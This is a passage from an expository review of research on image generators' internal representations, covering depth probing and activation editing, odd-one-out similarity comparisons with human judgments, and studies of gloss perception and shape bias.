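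The choice of baseline matters for the claim about early steps too. The pictures that Chen and colleagues decoded at each step still contained the remaining noise. But the network's noise estimate also implies an estimate of the finished code. In the notation used earlier for diffusion models, it is

(noisy code − b × estimated noise) / a.

This estimate, if decoded into a picture, might already show the hotel room. The network computes it from the noisy code and its own activations, so it can contain no more information about the final picture than they do, but it may contain just as much. *Probing Physics in Motion Diffusion Models Against Their Own Estimate* (Ghorbani, 2026) compared activations with the estimate in models that generate human movement. For balance and flight, adding a layer's activations to a well-tuned readout of the estimate improved the score by at most 0.01. The one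 clear exception was how fast a jumping body falls, where the gain was about 0.08 early on. Chen and colleagues' result is therefore good evidence that Stable Diffusion settles the layout early, but not that its activations contain information about depth that its current estimate lacks.

### Editing the activations

To test whether the network uses what the probes read, Chen and colleagues tried to move the main object without changing the prompt or the starting noise. The procedure had four steps:

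1. Take TRACER's outline of the object in the original picture and shift it by 90 to 120 pixels both horizontally and vertically, in a picture 512 pixels wide. The shifted outline is the target.
2. Start generating the picture again, pause at a self-attention layer, and adjust its activations until the probe's output matches the target. The probe's weights stay fixed.
3. Pass the edited activations on to the rest of the network. Do this at the self-attention layers in the second half of the network during the first five steps, then let the other ten steps run normally.
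4. Apply TRACER to the new picture and compare its outline with the target.

The adjustment changes the activations in proportion to the probe's weights. Suppose a position has only two activations, 2 and 1, and a depth probe has weights of 0.5 and −1. The estimated depth is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. Adding the weights to the activations gives 2.5 and 0, which raises the estimate to 1.25. The actual program made many small changes of roughly this kind, using the gradient of the probe's error.

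Each of the 371 test pictures had five targets. The median Dice coefficient between the new outline and the target was 0.69, compared with 0.46 for the original outline. Chen and colleagues also shifted the target a little further each time to produce a series of pictures in which a motorbike moves across the scene. Edits at later steps couldn't effectively move the object.

To change depth, the researchers shifted the whole depth map and edited all the self-attention layers during the first three steps. The median error between the requested map and MiDaS's map of the new picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the original picture.

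These comparisons use no edit as the baseline, rather than an equally large edit in an arbitrary direction. Despite this flaw, the evidence that the network uses the object's location is fairly strong, because an arbitrary edit might spoil the picture but would be unlikely to put the object in the requested place.

The evidence that the network uses depth itself is weaker. Shifting a depth map also shifts the outline of everything in it, so the edit could have worked by moving shapes without the network using distance. In the only experiment that changed distance separately, Chen and colleagues added a second object to the depth map and moved it farther away in stages. In the pictures, the new object looked more distant, sometimes blurred and in one case smaller. They had shrunk the object in the requested map to respect perspective, so the map specified the smaller size but not the blur.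 They edited these maps by hand and reported examples rather than scores.

### Physical depth and perceived depth

Because the depth labels come from MiDaS, a probe's score measures how well it agrees with MiDaS. If MiDaS labels a mirror as an opening in the wall, a probe that reproduces the error scores better than one that gives the wall's correct depth. The intervention has the same problem, since the networks that supplied the targets were also used to evaluate the results.

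Zhan, Zheng and colleagues (2023), in *A General Protocol to Probe Large Vision Models for 3D Physical Understanding*, avoided it by using annotated photographs. They added noise to each photograph's code, ran Stable Diffusion's denoising network on it, and averaged the activations over marked regions. A linear classifier then answered yes-or-no questions about pairs of regions. The score is the probability that the classifier ranks a random "yes" pair above a random "no" pair, so guessing gives 50 percent. For comparison they tested DINOv2, the vision encoder described earlier, and VQGAN, an image generator that predicts tokens:

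| Question about two regions | Stable Diffusion | DINOv2 | VQGAN |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is A farther away than B? | 99.6 | 99.7 | 91.8 |
| Are they on the same plane? | 96.3 | 94.5 | 81.3 |
| Is one the other's shadow? | 95.4 | 95.8 | 89.0 |
| Does B support A? | 92.1 | 92.8 | 84.1 |
| Are their planes perpendicular? | 86.0 | 82.1 | 62.0 |
| Are they parts of one partly hidden object? | 84.8 | 84.4 | 78.4 |
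| Are they made of the same material? | 83.6 | 83.5 | 65.5 |

So depth is decodable from Stable Diffusion's activations even when the labels are measurements. The near-perfect score is less impressive than it looks because Zhan and colleagues kept only pairs in which one region was at least 1.2 times as far away as the other, since people find closer pairs hard to judge. Even VQGAN scored 91.8. The models' scores differ much more on the perpendicular planes. Training to generate images doesn't explain the pattern, since DINOv2 does about as well as Stable Diffusion and VQGAN does worse than both.

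People misjudge distances in systematic ways, so measured depth still differs from perceived depth. *Accuracy Does Not Guarantee Human-Likeness* (2025) compares people's depth judgments at 16 points in each photograph with depth networks' estimates, after removing the part of the correlation that true depth explains. Some networks partly reproduce the human errors, but in the paper's examples the accurate networks are not the humanlike ones. Many researchers also stretch and shift each depth map to fit the true depths before computing its error, which can hide differences that people notice. *Toward A Better Understanding of Monocular Depth Evaluation* (2025) finds that such scores don't match human judgments, because people are sensitive to the distortions that stretching and shifting introduce.

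Chen and colleagues' experiment therefore does not show whether Stable Diffusion represents depth as people perceive it. Researchers could test this directly by asking viewers which of two points in a generated picture looks nearer and fitting probes to their answers. Viewers' answers are arguably the best standard available for generated pictures, since no real scene exists to measure.

### Newer generators

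Later systems can draw good depth maps when prompted. In *Image Generators are Generalist Vision Learners*, Gabeur, Long and colleagues (2026) gave Google's image generator Nano Banana Pro a small amount of extra training in drawing depth and other properties as color-coded images. On four collections of photographs, an average of 92.9 percent of its depth estimates were close to the measured distance (within a factor of 1.25, in the usual definition of this score), compared with 91.8 percent for the specialist network Depth Anything 3. The extra training used only computer-rendered depth, so the skill carried over to real photographs. But because the model was trained on depth maps, the result doesn't show how much it represented about depth beforehand.

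Liu, Lin and Chen (2026), in *Open-Source Image Editing Models Are Zero-Shot Vision Learners*, prompted three open image editors for a grayscale depth map without the extra training. The best scores on the same measure were 82.2 and 86.8 percent on two collections of indoor scenes but only 54.8 percent outdoors, even after each map was stretched and shifted to fit the true depths. Such scores also depend on whether a model follows the requested format. LongCat, which did best on one of the indoor collections, did very badly at drawing the orientation of surfaces, averaging an error of 68 degrees, because it often produced a stylized picture instead. A model that can draw a depth map on request must also have learned somewhere what depth maps look like.

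An image generator can produce incorrect pictures even when scene geometry can be decoded from its representations. According to *ControlVP* (2025), text-to-image models such as Stable Diffusion often draw buildings whose parallel edges don't converge on a common vanishing point. *Shedding Light* (2026) notes that inconsistent lighting often reveals that an otherwise photorealistic image was generated.

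The most careful later test, Ding's *Beyond the Training Cameras* (2026), examined viewpoint rather than depth. Ding rendered scenes with a red and a blue sphere and moved the camera around them while keeping both centers at the same pixels. Linear probes on eight models, four of them diffusion models, recovered the viewing direction to within 7 degrees on average; guessing would give an error of 90 degrees. But a small neural network that received only measurements of the spheres and their shadows did equally well, with an error of 3.6 degrees. When Ding tested camera positions outside the range used for fitting, the network's error rose to 63 degrees, while the probes' errors stayed between 6 and 9 degrees on seven of the eight models and reached 22 on Stable Diffusion 3. The result was much weaker with scanned household objects, and no single code for direction worked across pairs of objects.

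Ding also edited the activations of PixArt-α, a 2023 text-to-image model. Information about the viewpoint lay mostly along two directions in one layer's activations. Removing the variation along them raised the error of a probe on the next layer from 7 to 37 degrees, while removing as much variation elsewhere had little effect, so later layers use this information. Yet when Ding set these activations to a viewpoint 90 or 180 degrees away throughout generation, the view turned by at most 7 degrees. The edits instead changed the spheres' material, the shadows and the texture of the ground. Only eight pictures were suitable for this test.

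Later work thus confirms that depth and related geometry can be decoded from image generators, but it only partly supports the claim that editing a decoded feature changes the scene accordingly. Differences between the two interventions may explain their different results. Chen and colleagues edited activations across the whole picture, for a feature that has a value at every position. Ding edited a code for direction that came from the two spheres, and suggests that the viewpoint of the generated scene depends on evidence spread over the floor, shadows and background, which that edit doesn't reach.

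## Which object is the odd one out: comparing similarity in models and people

Probes and edits examine one feature at a time. They don't show how much each feature affects the similarity between two things inside the model. Psychologists study this in people by asking them which objects are most alike, and researchers can compute an answer to the same question from a model's activations.

### The task

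In the odd-one-out task, a participant sees pictures of three objects, such as a suit, a flamingo and a car, and picks the one least like the other two. Nobody tells participants what to compare, so color, shape, use and category can all count. The largest set of such judgments uses photographs from THINGS, a database of 1,854 kinds of object. *THINGS-data, a multimodal collection of large-scale datasets for investigating object representations* (Hebart, Contier and colleagues, 2023) describes 4.70 million choices by 12,340 people. Covering every possible triplet once would take 1.06 billion choices.

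The third object affects the choice. *Revealing interpretable object representations from human behavior* (2019) gives the example of a tomato and milk, which people might pair when the third object is a table but perhaps not when it is wine. Combining many triplets gives a more general measure of two objects' similarity, which is the share of trials containing both in which people kept them together.

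The odd-one-out task has no correct answer, and people often disagree. Hebart and colleagues put the noise ceiling for predicting a single choice at about 68 percent, compared with 33.3 percent for guessing. When the same person saw a triplet again 16 to 20 trials later, they made the same choice 86 percent of the time. Memory may explain some of that consistency, but the gap between 68 and 86 percent suggests that people differ in which features they weigh most.

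People's odd-one-out choices depend on what they know about objects as well as what they see. *Visual Similarity in Adult Word Extension and Artificial Word Learning* (2026) warns that THINGS judgments are not a pure measure of visual similarity. A model could therefore often agree with people just by sorting objects into the right categories.

### From numbers to a choice

To get a model's choice, a program runs each photograph through the network, records a list of numbers (a vector) for it, and computes the similarity of each pair of vectors. The object outside the most similar pair is the odd one out. *Aligning machine and human visual representations across abstraction levels* measures similarity with the dot product, which multiplies matching entries and sums the products. Other studies use cosine similarity, which is the dot product divided by the product of the two vectors' lengths.

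Suppose a model represents each object by two numbers. The first is color, from 0 for not red to 3 for bright red, and the second is kind, with 1 for food and 0 for anything else. A tomato is (3, 1), a banana (0, 1) and a fire engine (3, 0). A second model has the same features but multiplies color by 0.1 and kind by 3:

| Pair | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| Tomato and banana | 3 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | 0.3 × 0 + 3 × 3 = 9 |
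| Tomato and fire engine | 3 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 9 | 0.3 × 0.3 + 3 × 0 = 0.09 |
| Banana and fire engine | 0 × 3 + 1 × 0 = 0 | 0 × 0.3 + 3 × 0 = 0 |
| Odd one out | banana | fire engine |

Cosine similarity gives the same two choices. As in the earlier mug example, both features are decodable either way, and only their weights differ.

The comparison described earlier is called representational similarity analysis. It correlates a model's similarity values for all pairs of items with people's. With 48 objects there are 1,128 pairs. For the three pairs in the table, the correlation between the two models is −0.40. Because the method uses only relations between items, it can compare a model that has thousands of numbers per image with people, for whom no such list exists. But a single correlation doesn't show which features cause a mismatch.

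### Stable Diffusion's choices

In *An Analysis of Human Alignment of Latent Diffusion Models* (2024), Linhardt, Morik and colleagues tested three versions of Stable Diffusion on the THINGS task. They encoded each photograph, added noise, ran the denoising network once, and recorded the activations after each block of layers. They averaged these activations over all positions in the picture and compared photographs by the cosine similarity of their averages.

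At its best layer, Stable Diffusion 1.5 agreed with people on 45.3 percent of triplets, version 2.1 on 43.3 percent, and Turbo, a faster version, on 45.5 percent. The ceiling was 67.2 percent, so the models covered only about 29 to 36 percent of the range between guessing and the ceiling. These scores are similar to those of networks trained only on ImageNet, a much smaller collection than Stable Diffusion's training data, and below the average of the models tested in *Human alignment of neural network representations* (2022). Being able to draw almost any object evidently didn't make the models' similarity judgments especially humanlike, at least for these models from 2022 and 2023.

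Earlier work on smaller diffusion models had found the most meaningful directions in the bottleneck, the narrowest layer of the U-Net. In Stable Diffusion, agreement was highest in an intermediate block after the bottleneck, although in version 1.5 the bottleneck did almost as well. Linhardt and colleagues also fitted linear probes for 45 dimensions of human similarity from *VICE* (2022), a model of the THINGS choices. Most dimensions were easiest to decode from the same intermediate block, but red, green and yellow were easier to decode from layers nearer the network's input and output. A score from one layer may therefore understate how much color information the network represents.

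Agreement changed little until at least 30 percent of the noising steps and then declined. Adding the prompt "a photo of a" followed by the object's name largely prevented the decline. Much of this improvement probably comes from the name itself, which identifies the object even at high noise, when little of the photograph is left. When Linhardt and colleagues compared only the encodings of the names, without any pictures, agreement was 44.3 percent for version 1.5 and 48.5 percent for the other two. For version 2.1, that is higher than any layer reached from the picture alone.

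The way the researchers measured similarity could also partly explain the low scores. Averaging over positions discards the layout of the picture, though skipping that step didn't improve agreement in the layers Linhardt and colleagues checked. They also suggest cosine similarity may be the wrong measure for these models.

*FoMo* (2026) uses a different measure, based on the step at which two images' paths through the generation process separate. Its researchers made five variants of each of 190 photographs by adding different amounts of noise and then removing it. Thirty people ranked the variants by similarity to the original, and their rankings correlated at 0.970 with the order the measure predicts. This is a much easier test, because variants made with more noise naturally resemble the original less. It also compares only versions of the same picture, so it provides little evidence about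 whether a tomato belongs with a banana or a fire engine.

### Models that answer questions

Stable Diffusion only produces images, so researchers have to compute its odd-one-out choice from its activations. They can ask a vision-language model directly, because it takes in pictures and text and replies in text. Even if such a model agrees closely with people, that is not evidence about image generators.

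In *Human-like object concept representations emerge naturally in multimodal large language models*, Du, Fu and colleagues (2024) repeated the 4.7 million human trials with two models that are now several generations old. Gemini Pro Vision 1.0 received the photographs, while ChatGPT-3.5 received only written descriptions. From each model's choices, the researchers fitted 66 non-negative numbers for every object, one for each dimension, so that the similarities between objects predicted the choices. Hebart and colleagues had also found 66 dimensions in the human choices, many easy to name, such as "animal-related" or "red".

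Forty-two of Gemini's 66 dimensions and 31 of ChatGPT's correlated strongly (above 0.4) with a human dimension. Both models and people had dimensions for animals, food, vehicles and electronics. But neither model had specific dimensions for colors such as red or black, although Gemini had some for shape. The models also divided some categories more finely than people did, for example by separating vegetables from other food. In one of the study's examples, people chose the odd one out by redness, while ChatGPT chose by whether the objects were protective.

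People's judgments also drew on more features at once. Du and colleagues needed 7 to 13 dimensions per object to keep 95 to 99 percent of the accuracy in predicting people's choices, compared with 2 to 10 for Gemini's and 3 to 8 for ChatGPT's.

The similarities implied by a model's answers can differ considerably from those computed from its internal features. Du and colleagues tested this with Qwen2-VL, an open vision-language model, on 48 objects. The similarities implied by its answers correlated at 0.70 with people's, while those computed from its image features correlated at 0.42. The two sets correlated at 0.38 with each other. The image features come from the vision part of the model, but the answers also depend on the language part, which may add knowledge about objects or affect which features are compared. Comparing Gemini's answers with Stable Diffusion's activations therefore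 reflects both differences between the models and differences in how similarity was measured.

Asking a model to judge similarity directly doesn't always produce close agreement with people. In *Human and machine perception of material similarities*, a study of materials rather than objects, OpenAI's GPT-4o made the same choice as people on 47 percent of triplets, compared with 33 percent expected by chance.

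Sanders, Dickson and colleagues (2025), in *Vision-language models learn the geometry of human perceptual space*, looked for individual perceived features in models' similarity judgments. They had models rate the visual similarity of all 64,620 pairs of 360 rock photographs from 1 to 9. Multidimensional scaling then placed each rock at a point in an eight-dimensional space, so that rocks rated as similar lay close together. The researchers rotated and stretched this space to match human ratings and correlated the two, one feature at a time. For two models that don't answer questions, they used distances between image features instead of ratings:

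| Model | Lightness | Grain size | Shininess | Red–green hue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-72B (ratings) | 0.92 | 0.82 | 0.86 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o (ratings) | 0.93 | 0.86 | 0.91 | 0.32 |
| CLIP, trained to match images with captions (distances) | 0.86 | 0.84 | 0.84 | 0.09 |
| ResNet-50, a classifier (distances) | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.71 | 0.01 |

These correlations show which features affect a model's judgments, but not whether those features carry the same weight as in people's judgments, because the researchers could stretch each dimension separately. When they used ten dimensions for GPT-4o instead of eight, its correlation for hue rose from 0.32 to 0.80. Sanders and colleagues conclude that the information about hue was there but spread over additional dimensions. The result is also consistent with hue having so little weight in GPT-4o's judgments that eight dimensions leave most of it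 out.

Sanders and colleagues then used the spaces to predict how people sort rocks into categories. In a simple model of categorization, the space from GPT-4o explained about 89 percent of the variation in people's answers, compared with 83.5 percent for the space from people's own similarity ratings. The human space was noisy because most pairs had only one or two ratings, so this result doesn't mean that GPT-4o represents rocks in a more human way than people do. The advantage also shrank to less than one percentage point when they added five more human-rated features and fitted a weight for each dimension.

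### Weights that depend on context

Weights that are correct for one comparison may be wrong for the next. *Context Sensitivity Improves Human-Machine Visual Alignment* (Born, Neuhäuser and colleagues, 2026) used judgments that people had made in the context of a particular image. In one example, the three pictures show a dog, a canoe and a horse-drawn cart. A model with fixed weights chose the dog as the odd one out, since the canoe and the cart are both vehicles. People had judged the pictures in the context of a deer, and they chose the canoe because the other two pictures contain animals.

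Born and colleagues trained a small network that uses the context image to compute new weights:

similarity of i and j in context c = xᵢᵀ A_c xⱼ,

where xᵢ and xⱼ are the image representations and the matrix A_c sets the weight of each feature and combination of features. If A_c gives color a weight of 1 and kind a weight of 1, the formula reproduces the first model in the tomato example. Weights of 0.01 and 9 reproduce the second, because multiplying a feature by some factor multiplies its contribution to the dot product by the square of that factor. Letting the weights depend on context improved accuracy by up to 15 percent over a version with fixed weights.

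The networks in this experiment learned by classifying images, by matching images with text, or from unlabeled images, and none of them generates images. But the result also affects how to interpret Stable Diffusion's scores, because Linhardt and colleagues computed one fixed similarity for each pair of objects, whatever the third object was, and people don't seem to judge similarity that way.

### When fitting makes models look alike

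Researchers often fit a model's representation to human choices before measuring agreement. They multiply each list of activations by a matrix of weights, which they adjust so that the resulting similarities best predict the choices, and then test the fitted representation on new images. Linhardt and colleagues also did this for Stable Diffusion. Its agreement with people rose substantially, but ended only slightly above that of similarly fitted models trained on much less data.

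Avitan and Golan (2025), in *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation*, tested whether such fitting can identify the model that most resembles people. Nobody knows the right answer for real human data, so they simulated data for which they did know it:

1. They fitted 20 vision models to the THINGS choices and added enough randomness to match the disagreement between people.
2. They picked one fitted model and used it to generate artificial choices.
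3. They fitted all 20 models again, from scratch, to the artificial choices.
4. They checked whether the model that had generated the choices also predicted new ones best.

Fitted accuracy did not reliably identify the model that had generated the choices. With 4.2 million artificial choices, the generating model was the most accurate less than 80 percent of the time, and with 100,000, less than half the time. Picking a model at random would succeed 5 percent of the time. The errors were systematic, with one version of CLIP often the most accurate on data that another model had generated. Limiting every model to 500 features didn't help. On the real human choices, several fitted models came close to the noise ceiling, and none was significantly better than all the others.

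Fitting causes this problem because it changes the representational geometry the comparison is supposed to measure. Avitan and Golan found that all the models moved toward the geometry of VICE, which stands in for people because its makers fitted it directly to human choices. The procedure often failed to identify models that started far from VICE and moved a lot. In the tomato example, two multiplications were enough to change the odd one out from the banana to the fire engine, and a full matrix for a layer with 1,280 activations has more than 1.6 million adjustable weights.

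A high fitted score is therefore mainly evidence that the features people use can be decoded from the model. An unfitted score depends on the weights the model itself gives those features, so Stable Diffusion's 43 to 45 percent is the better measure of whether it weighs features as people do. In Avitan and Golan's study, leaving models unfitted made them easier to tell apart, but they predicted human choices much less well. As one remedy, Avitan and Golan suggest choosing test images on which the models disagree, as Guo and colleagues did with faces.

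The simulations cover one task and one set of models, so the exact percentages won't apply to other comparisons. They also make the problem easier than it really is, because the right model is always among the candidates. In a comparison with people, all the candidates may be wrong.

### Generators that agree with each other

If models trained in different ways arrive at similar representations, those representations might also resemble people's. In *Characterizing universal object representations across vision models*, Mahner, Lam and colleagues (2026) found some support for this idea. For each of 162 vision models, they broke down the similarities between 22,248 THINGS images into 50 dimensions and measured how often each dimension recurred in other models. Models with more of the widely shared dimensions predicted human similarity judgments better.

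Human raters could usually interpret the widely shared dimensions but found no clear meaning in 78 percent of the least shared ones. Yet the least shared dimensions contributed about as much to a model's similarities as the others. A model can therefore represent much of what people notice and still give considerable weight to features that people can't identify. The training methods Mahner and colleagues list are classification, learning from images without labels, and matching images with text, so the result may not hold for image generators.

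Badrinath, Bhalla and colleagues (2024), in *All Roads Lead to Rome?*, directly compared five generators trained on photographs of celebrities' faces: a GAN, a diffusion model, two kinds of VAE, and a normalizing flow, which turns noise into an image through steps that can be reversed exactly. In a method called stitching, they fitted a linear map from one model's codes to another's. They then encoded a face with the first model, converted the code with the map, and decoded it with the second.

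Codes from the normalizing flow and from a VAE with a fixed codebook worked well with the other models' decoders, and the resulting faces resembled the originals. Codes from the ordinary VAE and the diffusion model did barely better than random codes. The VAE had lost too much detail in encoding. For the diffusion model, the researchers used the heavily noised image as the code, so its poor result is weak evidence about the activations of the denoising network. Resemblance can also be misleading, because the GAN's decoder produced a convincing face from every model's codes.

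Badrinath and colleagues conclude that better generators have more similar representations, but they didn't compare those representations with human judgments, and a linear map can hide the differences that the odd-one-out task measures. Ramidi and Scharp (2026), in *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis*, argue that if a simple linear map can match two representations, the relations between items are essentially the same in both. This is true of a rotation, which leaves every distance unchanged, but not of a map that stretches some features more than others. The two models in the tomato example could be stitched together without error by multiplying color by 0.1 and kind by 3, but they would still choose different odd ones out, one the banana and the other the fire engine.

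## Gloss, shape and texture: does a generative objective make a model see more as people do?

Stable Diffusion's odd-one-out choices were about as close to people's as those of networks trained only to classify. For gloss and object shape, however, researchers have reported that generative models come closer to human perception than discriminative models, which learn to label images. The training objective could explain this difference, but the models compared usually differ in other ways too, such as their architecture, their training data and the sharpness of their input images. Experiments from 2026 have begun to separate these causes.

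### Gloss learned without labels

In *Unsupervised learning predicts human perception and misperception of gloss*, Storrs, Anderson and Fleming (2021) trained a generator on 10,000 computer-rendered pictures of bumpy surfaces. About half the surfaces were nearly matte and the rest were glossy. Color, lighting and the depth of the bumps varied at random. The generator, a PixelVAE, received no labels. It compresses a picture into a code of ten numbers, then predicts each pixel from that code and the pixels it has already produced. For comparison, the researchers trained a classifier on the same pictures to tell high gloss from low gloss, and used a ten-number layer near its output as its code.

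A linear boundary in the PixelVAE's code separated glossy from matte surfaces with 99.3 percent accuracy. The distance of a picture's code from that boundary was then used to predict how glossy the picture would look. Twenty observers rated the gloss of 50 new surfaces, from almost matte to almost mirrorlike, on a scale from 1 to 6. The PixelVAE's predictions explained 84 percent of the variation in the ratings, and the classifier's explained 40 percent. The true reflectance of the surfaces explained 73 percent, so the PixelVAE predicted people's impressions better than the physical property did.

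The PixelVAE could predict people's gloss judgments because it shared some of their errors. People often see a bumpier surface as glossier even when the material is the same. Storrs and colleagues rendered sequences of seven surfaces with the same material and increasingly deep bumps, then showed people 20 sequences chosen because the two kinds of network disagreed on them. The PixelVAE had a median R² of 0.71, where 1 is a perfect prediction, while the classifier had −1.45, which is worse than predicting the average every time. Random sequences would probably have produced a smaller gap. In another test, with 40 pairs of surfaces, the PixelVAE's predictions correlated at 0.70 with people's judgments, only slightly better than the 0.64 for features from a network trained to recognize objects.

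The PixelVAE also used the information to generate pictures. When Storrs and colleagues moved a code in the glossier direction and generated new pictures from it, observers ranked the pictures in nearly the intended order. But moving the highlights sideways, so that they no longer matched the shape of the surface, didn't measurably change the predicted gloss. People see highlights as gloss only when they fit the surface's shape. Storrs and colleagues suspect that still pictures from a single viewpoint gave the network too little information about shape.

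Of 14 PixelVAEs with different settings, 11 predicted people's judgments better than any of the 14 classifier variants, and the other three had failed to train. Training a supervised network on continuous gloss values instead of two categories narrowed the gap but didn't close it. But the PixelVAEs and the supervised networks had different architectures, so the comparison couldn't show that the generative objective caused the advantage.

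### Turning image generators into classifiers

A text-to-image generator can also label pictures. Jaini, Clark and Geirhos (2023), in *Intriguing Properties of Generative Classifiers*, tested two diffusion models, Imagen and Stable Diffusion. For each picture, their program added noise, had the model estimate the clean picture from a prompt such as "A bad photo of a dog", and repeated this for 16 kinds of object. It chose the label c with the smallest

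average of w(t) × ‖x − x̂(x_t, c, t)‖²,

where x is the picture or its compressed code, x_t is the noisy version, x̂ is the model's estimate of x, and w(t) is the weight for noise level t. They also tested Parti, a next-token model, which directly gives a probability for the picture's tokens under each prompt.

The researchers used pictures that combine the shape of one object with the texture of another, such as a dog with the texture of a clock. According to *On the Reliability of Cue Conflict and Beyond* (2026), the set contains 1,280 such pictures, made with software that transfers the texture of one image to another. The score is

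shape bias = shape answers / (shape answers + texture answers).

Imagen scored 0.99, Stable Diffusion 0.93 and Parti 0.92. People averaged 0.96, while ResNet-50, a standard classifier, scored 0.21.

Prompt wording affects these scores. CLIP, which matches pictures with text, scored 0.57 when Jaini and colleagues averaged over 80 prompts per label but 0.80 with a single prompt. The generators also used a single prompt, so 0.80 is the fairer comparison, and their advantage over CLIP is then much smaller.

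Shape bias also ignores answers that match neither object. A model that gives 8 shape answers, 2 texture answers and 90 wrong ones scores 0.80, the same as a model that gives 80 shape answers and 20 texture answers. The pictures also don't separate the two cues cleanly, because the texture often brings color and pieces of outline with it, as *ImageNet-trained CNNs are not biased towards texture* (2025) points out. People in the original experiments answered by clicking silhouette-like icons, which may have encouraged them to go by shape. According to *Visual Anagrams Reveal Hidden Differences in Holistic Shape Processing Across Vision Models* (2025), removing the texture from the background can raise a model's score even though the object's shape stays the same. The score therefore measures which cue more often determines the answer in a particular set of pictures, and it reveals little about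 how well a model represents shape.

A preference for shape over texture doesn't mean that a model bases its answer on the object, either. In *How Do Diffusion Classifiers Decide?*, Fathi, Ayar and colleagues (2026) compared a classifier built from Stable Diffusion 2 with a version of CLIP that has the same text encoder. Changing the background reduced the diffusion classifier's accuracy much more than CLIP's. This is plausible because the diffusion classifier adds up errors over the whole picture, so a large background can outweigh a small object. But on pictures of two fruits in their natural colors, the diffusion classifier gave one fruit the other's color 64 percent of the time, compared with 87 percent for CLIP. Fathi and colleagues didn't test people on these tasks.

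### Blur as a rival explanation

Jaini and colleagues suggested that the noise in diffusion training teaches models to ignore fine texture. To test this, they trained and tested a ResNet-50 on pictures with similar noise, and its shape bias rose from 0.21 to 0.78. *Low-Pass Filtering Improves Behavioral Alignment of Vision Models* (Wolff, Klein and colleagues, 2026) offers a simpler explanation for Imagen's shape bias. Jaini and colleagues had shrunk the pictures to 64 by 64 pixels before giving them to the model, which removes much of the fine texture.

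Wolff and colleagues therefore removed fine detail from the pictures they gave to an already trained version of CLIP. They either blurred each picture or shrank it to 64 pixels and enlarged it again. They also measured accuracy on 17 sets of altered pictures, such as sketches and noisy photographs, and error consistency, which shows whether a model and a person get the same pictures wrong:

error consistency = (observed agreement − expected agreement) / (1 − expected agreement).

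Agreement here means both are right or both are wrong. If each is right 80 percent of the time, they would agree 68 percent of the time by chance (0.8² + 0.2²). If they actually agree 84 percent of the time, their error consistency is 0.5.

| Person or model | Shape bias | Accuracy | Error consistency with people |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.43 |
| Imagen | 0.99 | 0.71 | 0.31 |
| Stable Diffusion | 0.93 | 0.69 | 0.26 |
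| Parti | 0.92 | 0.58 | 0.23 |
| CLIP, original pictures | 0.60 | 0.78 | 0.28 |
| CLIP, pictures shrunk to 64 pixels | 0.91 | 0.75 | 0.35 |
| CLIP, blurred pictures | 0.96 | 0.72 | 0.37 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.21 | 0.56 | 0.21 |
| ResNet-50 with diffusion noise | 0.78 | 0.43 | 0.18 |

Blurring raised CLIP's shape bias to the human average and its error consistency well above Imagen's, without any further training. Wolff and colleagues think blurring works because it imitates the conditions of the human experiments, in which people saw each picture for only a fifth of a second. The visual system picks up less fine detail in so short a time. The blur that best matched known human sensitivity at that duration was also close to the blur that maximized error consistency. The noise-trained ResNet-50 gained shape bias, but its errors overlapped less with people's.

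These results show that removing detail can produce scores like Imagen's, but not that it caused Imagen's scores, because Wolff and colleagues didn't test Imagen on sharper pictures. Shrinking can't explain the shape bias of the other two generators, Stable Diffusion and Parti, which received 512-pixel and 256-pixel pictures respectively. The noise added during classification may hide texture from Stable Diffusion, but Parti's method adds no noise. Their shape bias still needs an explanation, but their error consistency doesn't, because it is no better than that of CLIP with the original pictures.

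### Changing only the objective

To isolate the effect of the objective, Chang Ortega, Le Lan and colleagues (2026), in *Not Too Generative, Not Too Discriminative*, used joint energy-based models. Such a model is an ordinary classifier whose scores also say how plausible a picture is. For a picture x and each label y, the network computes a score s(x, y). The energy is the negative of the score, E(x, y) = −s(x, y), so low energy means that the picture and the label fit together well. The energies define a joint probability,

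p(x, y) = exp(−E(x, y)) / Z,

where Z makes the probabilities of all possible pictures and labels add up to 1. Two further probabilities follow from it:

p(y | x) = exp(s(x, y)) / Σ exp(s(x, y′)), and p(x) = Σ exp(s(x, y′)) / Z,

with both sums running over all labels y′.

Suppose one picture scores 3 for "glossy" and 1 for "matte", and another scores 5 and 3. The scores differ by 2 for each picture, so the model gives both pictures an 88 percent probability of being glossy. But the second picture is about 7.4 times as probable as the first under p(x), because both its scores are higher by 2. Labeling therefore depends on the differences between scores, while plausibility also depends on their overall level.

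The network's training maximizes

α × k × log p(x) + (1 − α) × log p(y | x),

where α is the mixing weight and k keeps the two parts at a comparable strength. At α = 0 the network learns only to label, and at α = 1 only to model the pictures. Nobody can compute Z exactly, so the generative part works by comparison. The program starts from stored samples and changes them in 20 small, noisy steps toward lower energy. Training then lowers the energy of real pictures and raises that of the samples.

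Chang Ortega and colleagues trained networks with 11 weights, from 0 to 1 in steps of 0.1. Within each test, every network had the same architecture and training data. The networks trained on ImageNet worked with codes from a Stable Diffusion image compressor instead of pixels. The six tests were:

| What the test compares with people | Measure | Human reference | Best weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which distorted patch is closer to the original | agreement with choices | 83% | 0.6 |
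| Gloss of rendered surfaces | correlation with ratings | none measured (maximum 1) | 0.5 |
| How people's labels for small photographs are distributed | cross-entropy, lower is better | 0.55 | 0.8 |
| Which altered pictures are hard | error consistency | 0.39 | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Shape against texture | shape bias | 0.96 | about 0.5 to 0.6 |
| Which parts of a photograph help identify the object | rank correlation, relative to agreement between people | 1 | 0.3 |

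Human baselines depend on how researchers calculate them. Wolff and colleagues put error consistency between people at 0.43 rather than 0.39. The 83 percent for patches is higher than the 73.9 percent that Zhang, Isola and colleagues found across all their test sets.

Shape bias rose steadily with the generative weight, and the best mixed networks came close to 0.7. All the networks received equally detailed pictures, so this is good evidence that the objective itself affects shape bias. Chang Ortega and colleagues suggest that a classifier can often do well using local texture, whereas a generative objective rewards pictures that make sense as a whole.

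They also applied the small steps toward lower energy to the test pictures before classifying them. This made the answers more shape-based in networks with a weight of 0.3 or more, but had almost no effect in the purely discriminative network. In the examples, the steps weakened fine texture and kept the overall shape. The generative objective may therefore act somewhat like blurring inside the network.

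### Is neither extreme ever best?

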